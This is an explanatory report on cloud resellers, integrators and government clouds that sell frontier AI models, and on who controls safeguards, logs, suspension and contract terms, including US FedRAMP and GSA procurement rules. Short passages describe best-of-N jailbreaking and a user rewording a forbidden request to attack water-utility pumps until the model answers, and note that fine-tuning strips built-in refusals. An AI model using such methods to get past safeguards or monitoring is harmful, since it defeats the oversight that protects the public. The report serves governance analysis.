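# Cloud resellers and control over how frontier AI models are used

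## How frontier models reach customers through clouds, and who can control their use

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Only a few laboratories train them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Each laboratory has a usage policy, a contractual list of things customers may not do with its models. But many large customers get the models without opening an account with a laboratory, either through a cloud company that already stores their data and bills them every month, or as part of software they buy from a contractor. Governments rely on these routes most because their security rules limit which computers may hold their data.

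A cloud reseller is a cloud company that offers another company's model to its own customers, usually under its own account, billing and terms. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the largest cloud companies (or hyperscalers), all do this. Reselling divides powers that a laboratory would otherwise hold alone. The laboratory writes the usage policy, but another company may own the machines, customer records and logs, and the laboratory may have no way of learning that a customer has broken a rule. Who can set limits on use, notice a breach and act on it depends mostly on which company operates the computers that run the model and which company holds the customer's account.

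### Five channels

The simplest channel is the laboratory's own website or API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model). The customer accepts the laboratory's terms, the laboratory runs the model, and no other seller is involved.

A hyperscaler's model marketplace is a catalogue of models from many makers, open to the cloud company's existing customers. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, which Google's documentation now calls Agent Platform.

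An integrator is a contractor, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, that builds a model into its own product and sells that product to the end user. The product usually runs on a hyperscaler's cloud, so there can be two companies between the AI lab and the end user.

A government cloud is a part of a commercial cloud that the provider keeps separate for government customers, with its own staff, security and access rules. One example is AWS GovCloud, where AWS added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September (AWS, 2026). A government cloud's security certification, under the federal FedRAMP programme or the Pentagon's Impact Levels, determines which agencies may use it.

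An air-gapped cloud is a government cloud for classified work that has no connection to the public internet. A new model gets in only when someone with the authority brings it in, and by default no record of its use gets out. Channels can also be combined, as when an integrator's product runs inside an air-gapped cloud. The laboratory is then separated from the user commercially by the integrator and physically by the air gap.

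### The levers over use

A laboratory trains refusals into a model before release. They are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so they go wherever the model goes and work without anyone monitoring its use. They are hard to adjust afterwards, so a laboratory that wants different refusals for one class of customer has to make a different model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security agencies. They are also not permanent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, found that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, removes the controls inside a model, though controls outside it can survive.

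Those outside controls are runtime safeguards, software around a running model that detects, records or blocks certain requests or answers. A common form is a classifier, a program that scores each request for danger. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The difference, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic sells Fable broadly and Mythos only to a limited set of customers.

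Logs matter because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each request looks like a failed attempt, and the pattern is visible only in stored logs. Whoever manages the customer's account can also check the customer's identity and suspend the account. Some proposed rules would make the identity check mandatory, as a "know-your-customer" duty to verify who a customer is and who owns it.

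On paper, contract terms are the most far-reaching control over how models are used. Google Cloud holds anyone who uses Claude in its marketplace to Anthropic's commercial terms, or to another agreement with Anthropic, and uses its own abuse monitoring to check that customers comply.

A laboratory can withhold its next model from a reseller or attach conditions to it, but the reseller often controls when older models are retired. For example, Google sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it operates, which can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. An older model with older safeguards may therefore stay in use after its developer has retired it.

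The table shows who usually holds each lever. The marketplace column covers the case where the cloud company runs the model. The entries in the three columns to its right follow from how those channels work, and a negotiated contract can change who holds those levers.

| Lever | Laboratory's own interface | Marketplace | Integrator's product | Government cloud | Air-gapped cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
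| Trained refusals | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory, unless the integrator fine-tunes the model | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Runtime safeguards | Laboratory | Cloud company, partly to the laboratory's design | Cloud company, plus the integrator's own | Cloud company, partly to the laboratory's design | Whoever operates the system, with the agency's consent |
| Logs | Laboratory | Cloud company and customer | Integrator; cloud company for what passes through its service | Cloud company and agency | Agency and the operator's cleared staff |
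| Identity checks and suspension | Laboratory | Cloud company | Integrator over its users; cloud company over the integrator | Cloud company over the agency; agency over its staff | Agency over its staff |
| Contract terms | Laboratory | Laboratory for the model, cloud company for the service | Integrator towards the user; laboratory and cloud company towards the integrator | As in the marketplace, unless the agency negotiates its own | Negotiated with the agency |
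| New versions | Laboratory | Laboratory supplies, cloud company schedules | As in the marketplace, and the integrator chooses when to switch | Laboratory supplies, after security approval | Laboratory supplies, agency admits |

### Differences within one marketplace

Customers can't tell from a marketplace's name who runs a given model in it. AWS sells Claude in two ways, and in both the customer signs in with an AWS account and pays through AWS. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the model. It keeps a dedicated deployment account for each model maker, which the maker cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff have no access to the computers that answer the requests. AWS also sets the criteria for access to each Claude model. A customer can raise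 its allowance to 5 million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute without Anthropic's approval, which implies that Anthropic has a say over higher limits.

The second product, Claude Platform on AWS, reverses the arrangement. Anthropic runs the model, and AWS handles sign-in, access permissions and billing. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the customer gets an Anthropic organisation account, accepts Anthropic's usage policy and sends prompts that Anthropic processes outside AWS. AWS still learns who the customer is and what it spends. Anthropic recommends Bedrock, the channel where it sees least, to the customers with the strictest security rules. These are organisations that need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5, or that want AWS to be the only company processing their data.

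Google Cloud offers the same choice between a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed Claude. In Microsoft Foundry, who operates a model depends on which laboratory made it. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, even under the "Hosted on Azure" option, which runs on Microsoft's computers, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A company can pick a GPT model and a Claude model from one catalogue and pay for both through Azure, but Microsoft employees would review its suspicious GPT prompts and Anthropic would review its suspicious Claude prompts.

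These arrangements determine what the laboratory learns after a platform detects abuse. On Bedrock, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share the retained prompts and answers with the model's maker. It emails the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to reply. The procedure does not require AWS to tell the laboratory which customer was involved.

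For OpenAI models, Microsoft first uses algorithms to look for signs of recurring abuse. When they find some, a sample of the customer's prompts goes to automated review, usually by another AI model, and Microsoft employees may then review it too. None of this data goes to OpenAI. Microsoft can also approve a customer for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends prompt storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can still restrict the account over severe or recurring abuse. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic's own safety systems flag text. In the Azure-hosted option, the flagged text stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's systems.

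Under Google's standard procedure, if a classifier detects suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, have employees assess them, and suspend the customer if the abuse is severe or continues. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and customers may be unable to opt out.

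It is unclear whether Anthropic receives any of that Google data, because the two companies' documents conflict. As of August 2026, Google's page requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let Google share the data with Anthropic, but under Anthropic's policy, retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's page may describe an older rule, since AWS once had the same one. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use them only in a mode that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since gone back to keeping the data inside its own cloud.

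Anthropic had no access to logs on Bedrock, but it could refuse to supply its strongest models without that access, and for a time AWS accepted the condition. A laboratory can use its control over supply to regain control it gave up by selling through a cloud, at least while customers want the new model badly enough.

### One prohibited request in five channels

Suppose a user asks a Claude model for working code to take control of the pumps at a city's water utility, which the usage policy forbids. The model may refuse in every channel, and many users would then give up, but this user keeps rewording the request until the model answers.

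Anthropic sees every attempt made through its own interface. A classifier may block an incoming request. If it doesn't, and the model is one of the strongest, Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days, and its automated systems can link the successful attempt to the failed ones. A small group of approved reviewers can then read the flagged conversation, and Anthropic can close the account. If the user was an employee acting alone, the employer may be the last to find out.

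On Bedrock, AWS handles the same steps. A classifier can still block a Fable request there, but AWS stores the traffic, has its own staff review the flag, writes to the customer and decides whether to suspend them. Anthropic might first learn of the attack from news reports. If the user had gone through Foundry, Anthropic would have received the flag and Microsoft might not have known about the attack.

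When someone uses a model through an integrator's product, the request reaches the cloud under the integrator's credentials. AWS makes each account holder responsible for what its end users type, so the warning email goes to the integrator, and perhaps only the integrator can work out which user sent the request. AWS could suspend the integrator's access, but that would cut off all the integrator's other users, so AWS has reason to enquire first.

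In a government cloud, the user is an agency's analyst. AWS states that the extra conditions on Fable 5.1 (data retention, safety review and access rules) apply wherever the model is offered, so they apply in GovCloud too. Flagged use there is hard to interpret, because the analyst may belong to a team that protects water utilities and needs to test an attack. AWS concedes on its public-sector blog that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and mentions law enforcement analysts reviewing threats. AWS would see the flag, but it has little basis for doubting the agency's explanation.

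In an air-gapped cloud, the model's refusals and any classifiers installed there still work, but alerts reach only the people inside. The agency can discipline an analyst who misuses the model, and cleared staff at the cloud company or the integrator may see the log if their contract allows it. The laboratory finds out only if the agency or one of those staff is permitted and willing to tell it.

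The water utility is an easy case because the request looks dangerous. A policy may also forbid tracking people without legal authority, and a request that breaches this rule might only ask the model to sort a table of phone records by place and time. A cyberattack classifier would not flag that request, and the model has no obvious reason to refuse it. Only someone who knows where the records came from could recognise the breach, and in the last three channels that person almost always works for the customer.

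### Blocking, watching and the roles of a cloud company

A choke point is an intermediary that many users depend on, so whoever controls it can block or watch them. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, distinguishes these two powers. A state with authority over a network's hub can cut off its opponents (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from the traffic (the panopticon effect). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT's data after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

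With hosted models, the power to monitor customers' use and the power to block it often belong to different companies. On Bedrock, AWS can do both. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS can block a customer by refusing the sign-in but cannot read the prompts, while Anthropic can do both. OpenAI can neither monitor nor block an individual customer of its models on Foundry unless it persuades Microsoft to help. In an air-gapped cloud, the laboratory cannot see how its model is used and can respond only by withholding updates, which leaves the installed model running. Because a few hyperscalers handle so much of the traffic, a government with legal authority over them can make them use whichever of these powers they have.

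Some researchers want governments to use this position deliberately. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that companies supplying computing power should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. They described four roles:

- As a securer, the company protects AI systems against theft and attack, the model's weights included.
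- As a record keeper, it maintains high-level information about who uses how much computing power.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities, certain of their activities and broad properties of their AI systems.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws computing power from customers that break the rules.

Heim and colleagues focused mainly on customers that rent raw computing power to train or run their own models. They left ready-made hosted models outside the paper's scope but acknowledged that the same roles could help there. The difference matters most for verification. From billing and basic technical data, a cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training or running a model and how much computing power it uses. The company can't learn finer details without access to the customer's code and data. When the cloud company hosts the model itself, it already processes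 every prompt, so it can check far more, but doing so intrudes far more on the customer.

AWS already performs all four roles in some form on Bedrock, but mostly under its own terms and its agreements with laboratories, whereas the proposal was for duties owed to a regulator. A company that polices use by contract can also agree to relax the policing, as Google does by exempting master-agreement customers by default.

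### Monitoring hosted models, and the privacy objection

The case for monitoring how models are used in the cloud has grown stronger as models gain more of their ability after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Position* (2026) that customers can get much more out of a finished model by giving it more computing time, better tools or data its maker never had. A laboratory's tests before release cannot anticipate all of these gains, so someone has to monitor actual use.

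Goemans and colleagues consider three ways for a cloud company to do so. It can check who its customers are. It can scan content, keeping and inspecting particular logs only when a precise classifier flags something such as work on a pathogen. Or it can look for unusual patterns of computing use, since a task like hunting for software flaws may consume far more than ordinary work. Each has a weakness. Critics have called identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy law. Content scanning on the necessary scale may be neither lawful nor commercially viable. Heavy use may become so common that an attacker no longer stands out. Goemans and colleagues think the signals work best together. A worrying classifier score plus a spike in computing use could justify opening specific logs, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer. They add that nobody has yet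 studied the feasibility in depth.

Ansari is more optimistic about the technology. Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of hosted models and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production, including request tracing, output filters and off-switches. That rating covers whether the technology exists, not how well it works. Ansari also scored each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three skill levels and four roles, such as end user or deployer (the organisation that runs the model for others). The off-switch was relevant to nine of the twelve. It was adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against two. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state acting as deployer, which is the relevant category for a government that runs a model on its own closed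 network.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty. Ansari left OpenAI's models on Azure out of the sample, arguing that the service is OpenAI's product inside Microsoft's business controls and would add little. That is fair for identifying which mechanisms exist, but it removes one of the most informative cases for determining who operates them, because on Azure the reviewers work for Microsoft and OpenAI sees no prompts.

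Privacy is the serious obstacle to monitoring queries. Ansari writes that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. Customers have acted on this objection. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry, where Anthropic processes the data. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its strongest models, many regulated businesses could not easily use them.

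Anthropic announced its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff handle them, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. On Bedrock, this exception runs to the end of December 2026.

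The arrangement makes sense for a bank, which mainly worries about a thief using an employee's password or an AI agent doing something it shouldn't, and wants to catch both. It is designed for cases where the customer is the victim of the misuse, so if the customer's own leaders ordered the forbidden work, the alert would go to them.

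## Security certification and contract terms in US government purchasing

Before a US agency can use a frontier model, it needs computers secure enough for its data and a contract to buy the service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers the security of the computers. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, writes many of the contract terms. The security rules affect whether a laboratory can see how an agency uses its model, and the contract terms affect what the laboratory can do about a use it has forbidden.

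### How FedRAMP certifies a service

FedRAMP certifies cloud services. It doesn't certify companies, and it covers a model only as part of the service that runs it. The traditional process has four steps:

1. The provider draws a boundary around all the computers, software and connections that will handle federal data, and writes a plan describing how it protects them.
2. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against a government catalogue of security controls, such as encryption, access rules and logging.
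3. An agency official reviews the results and, if the remaining risk is acceptable, authorises the agency to use the service.
4. Other agencies can reuse the same file when they make their own decisions, and the provider keeps reporting on weaknesses and changes.

A service's FedRAMP grade reflects how much harm a leak or loss of its data could do. The Pentagon's Impact Levels build on the FedRAMP assessment by adding military requirements, for example on how the provider separates military data from other customers' data and who may administer the system. FedRAMP covers only unclassified data, so a cloud service for secret work needs a separate review.

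| Grade | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Data whose leak or loss would do limited harm |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Data whose leak or loss would do serious harm |
| FedRAMP High | Data whose leak or loss would do severe or catastrophic harm |
| IL2 | Public and other non-sensitive military data |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
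| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |

A new service that runs on a certified cloud inherits much of that cloud's protection, including its guarded buildings, network defences and staff checks, so assessors can concentrate on what is new. This gives laboratories a strong reason to sell through a hyperscaler. To serve agencies from its own systems, a laboratory has to get all of those systems certified, while AWS can copy a model into a service that is already certified.

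The boundary matters most when data would cross it. If a hosted model sent every suspicious prompt to the laboratory for review, the laboratory's computers would become part of what the government has to trust, because an agency's prompts are federal data. The provider could extend the boundary to include those computers, send the prompts only to a service with its own certification at the right grade, or ask the agency to accept the risk. The easiest choice is usually not to connect the model to the laboratory. Purely technical telemetry, such as a server's load, is easier to let out than a list of prompts flagged by a safety classifier, because it reveals much less about the agency.

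### Claude's approval in June 2025

Agencies gained access to Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) describes the approval as covering Claude on one service, Bedrock, in one government cloud, AWS GovCloud. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the approval more loosely, stating that GSA and the Pentagon "granted Claude authorization".

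Anthropic's wording is more useful because the grade belonged to the cloud service, not to Claude itself. Google Cloud also offered Claude to agencies at FedRAMP High, but only at IL2. A military office with controlled information could therefore use Claude on AWS but not on Google Cloud, which made AWS a choke point for that office.

The first models in GovCloud were the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in the first half of 2024. Anthropic had released Claude 4 the month before the approval but listed it only as a possible later addition. Agencies therefore started with models that Anthropic had trained a year or more earlier to refuse certain requests.

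The certification process does not test what an agency will do with a model. An early draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* describes the programme's aim as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of agencies' data, and leaves agencies to apply their own, much broader criteria when they buy. Under the draft, FedRAMP could ask a supplier for extra information, including its responsible-use policy, but collecting the policy would not show whether anyone follows it. If an analyst used Claude in GovCloud to track people without legal authority, the service would still qualify for its High grade as long as the data stayed safe.

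An agency also can't tell from certification whether a model's refusals suit its work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the court, Anthropic then worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

### Whether the boundary keeps the laboratory out

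FedRAMP requires security for the data that monitoring produces, but it has no general ban on monitoring by AI laboratories. In practice, the security requirement leaves monitoring to the company that operates the certified service, which on Bedrock is AWS. In GovCloud, the data-sharing mode that Anthropic at first required for Claude Fable 5 would have sent agency data outside the FedRAMP boundary.

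A laboratory may learn nothing from safety software it has installed inside the boundary. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, records a risk score for each prompt, but the court found that Anthropic has no access to the scores and that the software can't intervene. A laboratory that wants to do the monitoring itself can do so more reliably by getting its own service certified.

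FedRAMP has made security authorisation easier. The traditional process often took more than a year, and in 2025 the programme began testing a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence that a service's protections are working. FedRAMP (2025) started the second phase of the pilot late that year and expected it to run until 31 March 2026. That phase added requirements meant to help agencies reuse each other's work and keep authorisations up to date. According to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), the federal chief information officer's office was also working on a "presumption of adequacy", under which agencies would accept the security work that a supplier had already done.

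AI services got a priority track within 20x. GSA (2025) announced it that August, on the recommendation of FedRAMP's board and the council of federal chief information officers. The track is for conversational AI that federal workers use routinely. Under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published, a service must:

- offer business features such as single sign-on, role-based access and real-time analytics
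- keep customers' data separate, and let nothing a model learns from that data leave the customer's environment without permission
- have demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council
- be available on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The data rule covers what a model learns through training, so on its face it doesn't stop a supplier from reviewing logs for abuse. The first service on the list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI runs that service itself, so it is the company inside the boundary and has monitoring powers it lacks when Microsoft hosts its models. But OpenAI was aiming only for a Low authorisation for the service, by early November 2025. Agencies with more sensitive data still needed a service with a higher authorisation, which at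 that point usually meant a hyperscaler's government cloud.

The fourth criterion links security certification to purchasing, because a supplier that wants priority has to sell through GSA's schedule and therefore accept GSA's contract terms.

### A usage policy on its way to an agency

Many sellers on GSA's schedule are licensed resellers, such as Carahsoft, that use their own federal contracts to sell other companies' technology. An agency that buys Claude this way may have no direct contract with Anthropic, and its only direct contract for the cloud service may be with the reseller.

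Anthropic's usage policy prohibits, for example, tracking people without legal authority, and Anthropic makes the policy a condition of offering Claude on Bedrock. AWS includes the policy in its terms for Bedrock customers. The reseller attaches those terms to its offer, and they become part of a federal contract when the agency places an order. Each company has to pass the rule on correctly, because the agency is not bound by terms left out of its contract.

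The Pentagon used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and the court describes those partners as the ones that agreed to the usage policy. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technologically and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

Federal purchasing rules also change the seller's standard terms, which GSA calls a "commercial supplier agreement". This includes terms of service and click-through licences in any format, so it would normally include a usage policy that those terms incorporate. When an agency buys a commercial product under a GSA contract, GSA's clause 552.212-4 automatically adds government protections to the seller's agreement, and these override any terms that conflict with them.

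These protections were in paragraph (w) for years, and were still there in January 2026, in GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026). They are now in paragraph (v), with little change in substance. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) set out the new text, which GSA's contracting staff had to use from 19 October 2026.

### What a supplier can do about a breach

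A supplier that believes an agency has broken the terms must keep supplying the service while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal law. Paragraph (v)(1)(iv) forbids the supplier to revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative, "except as allowed by this contract". GSA clause 552.232-78 applies the same rule to purchases outside the commercial procedure.

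The exception probably doesn't cover a right to suspend that appears only in the seller's standard terms, because the clause uses "this agreement" to mean those terms and "this contract" to mean the contract with the government. AWS can suspend an ordinary Bedrock customer over abuse, but to suspend an agency buying under this clause, it would need a right to do so in the government contract itself.

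The other remedies are weak too. A claim under the Contract Disputes Act goes first to the agency's own contracting officer, then to a board of appeals or a court. Ordinarily, only the company that holds the federal contract can bring the claim. Here that is the reseller, which has little interest in Anthropic's surveillance rule and good reason to keep its customer happy. The clause rules out binding arbitration unless agency guidance specifically authorises it, and a court order to stop the conduct unless a statute explicitly provides for one. If the seller's terms include a right to audit the agency's use, the seller may do so at its own expense, but the only consequence stated in the clause is an extra charge, which the agency doesn't have to pay while disputing it. An extra charge is a sensible remedy when an agency has installed software on too many computers, but it does little to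 address unlawful surveillance.

A laboratory also can't tighten its rules during a contract without the government's agreement. After an award, a supplier may revise its terms unilaterally only if the change isn't material, and any new term that changes the government's rights or obligations is material. If Anthropic discovered that its models were unexpectedly good at some dangerous task and banned that task in its usage policy, an agency with an existing contract could keep using the models for it until the agency signed a modification accepting the ban.

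Yet the clause leaves limits on use in place. An agency that ignores the surveillance rule, for example, is still in breach of contract. That has some value because agency lawyers and inspectors take contract terms seriously even when the supplier has no quick remedy. The clause also has no obvious effect on refusals already trained into the model, which are features of the product the agency bought. A laboratory can still decline to renew when the term ends, but it can't respond to a breach by cutting off service, its most immediate sanction against an ordinary customer.

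EPA, the Environmental Protection Agency, explained some of the government's practical reasons for these rules in a notice of October 2021. Sellers' standard terms may let them terminate a contract over an alleged breach, but federal contractors have a general duty to keep working during a dispute. The standard federal order of precedence didn't make clear which terms prevailed, so officials and companies had to spend time negotiating each licence. GSA had already confirmed in a final rule of February 2018 that its protections prevail over the seller's terms, and had defined a material change. An agency that depends on software to pay benefits or answer emergency calls can't easily let a supplier switch it off during a licence dispute.

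### The any-lawful-use term

An any-lawful-use term goes further by removing the usage policy's limits from the contract. Under such a term, lawful surveillance by an agency doesn't breach the contract, so the supplier has no grounds to dispute it.

The Pentagon made this its general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The court quotes this requirement from a subsection on "responsible AI", in which Hegseth promised less "utopian idealism" and more "hard-nosed realism". The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for such a term in autumn 2025, and wanted it to cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors too.

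The instruction applies to any contract for AI services, whether with a laboratory, a cloud company or an integrator. Suppose an integrator promises the Pentagon every lawful use of its product, but its supply agreement with the laboratory forbids domestic mass surveillance. The integrator would breach the supply agreement by allowing such surveillance and its Pentagon contract by blocking it. It can avoid this only by persuading the laboratory to lift the restriction or by switching to another model. The Pentagon can therefore put pressure on a laboratory with which it has no contract.

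### GSA's AI clause

On 6 March 2026 GSA proposed a similar permission, clause 552.239-7001, for purchases through its schedule. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have overridden the seller's other terms on AI, including its terms of service, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned contractors.

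GSA also followed an unusual procedure, issuing the draft as part of a routine update to its schedule contracts, without ordinary rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Suppliers at first had about two weeks to respond. GSA (2026) later extended the deadline to 3 April but said it would not formally answer comments.

A revised draft in June dropped the sweeping licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) counted this among several new protections for contractors, along with an exception for trade secrets and a chance to correct faults before the government ended a contract for cause. The new draft focused on protecting government data inside large language models. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*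 (2026), the draft required a prime contractor to pass its requirements far up the supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even if they had no part in the government contract.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule, and GSA has not given dates for that process. None of the changes Will describes restores the licence for every lawful purpose.

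The final clause still prevails over conflicting terms of service, including a contractor's own policies and click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This matters less to a laboratory than it would have under the March draft. That draft also permitted every lawful use, so almost any tighter limit in a usage policy would have conflicted with it. The final clause omits that permission, so a usage policy has much less to conflict with. A civilian agency's purchase can probably still include a ban on mass surveillance, for example, subject to the weak remedies in paragraph (v).

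The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or an office tool in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. A contractor's purely internal use of AI normally falls outside. The main duties and powers are these:

- The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes answers less accurate.
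- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- The government may run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".
- The government may suspend its own use of the model at any time.

The government can thus stop using a model whenever it likes, while a supplier that suspects misuse generally has to keep the service running.

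### Duties on the laboratory, and what they mean for monitoring

The final clause narrowed the duties on upstream companies, so they now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. It defines subcontractors to include any supplier or distributor that processes, transmits or handles such data in connection with the contract. Whether a laboratory is covered seems to depend on the channel. Anthropic arguably handles no government data on Bedrock, where AWS runs Claude, but it clearly does on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model itself.

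A laboratory may have the fewest obligations to the government when it sells through a cloud reseller, where it also sees the least of how its model is used. But it is still the company that knows whether a new version of the model has weaker guardrails. If the clause does not cover the laboratory, the prime contractor has to get that information through its own supply agreements, and it has seven days to report the change.

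The clause also affects monitoring. GSA's March draft counted metadata and logs as government data. The final text defines a "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test for deciding which data to protect.

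Abuse monitoring produces such records. A log showing that one office sent forty requests about a particular telephone network in a week could reveal an investigation, even without the text of the requests. Under the clause, cloud hosts and providers of security, support and maintenance may access government data only as needed to perform the contract. A cloud company can argue that checking for stolen passwords is part of running a secure service. A laboratory would find it harder to argue that it must read an agency's prompts to check compliance with a usage policy, particularly if the agency objects. FedRAMP's boundary makes it difficult to send logs to the laboratory, and the clause gives the agency a contractual reason to refuse.

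### Objections from suppliers and the case for uniform terms

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer of 2026. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the clause departed from commercial practice and did not make clear when it applied. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted tighter provisions on data ownership and a phased start. It also called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model, let alone have a contract through which to accept new duties.

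Other large suppliers, including Microsoft, objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model, and GSA largely adopted that approach. GSA also decided that the requirements on foreign control need not be passed on for fully open models, though they must be for open-weight ones.

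Reactions to the final text were milder. Tillipman's response to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" was *‘Hallelujah’*, which Will (2026) used in its headline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause a significant improvement but thought an official could still use its language on objectivity to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Both concerns also matter for usage policies, because a supplier that can't predict which behaviour officials will consider ideological may weaken refusals they dislike without being ordered to.

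By then most of the industry's complaints were about data, cost and paperwork. The disagreement over lawful use is more basic. The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide what it does, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold veto power over it. There is also a practical argument. If companies set their own limits, an agency that uses four models through three clouds could face several different lists of forbidden uses, and an analyst might be allowed to perform a task with one model but not with another.

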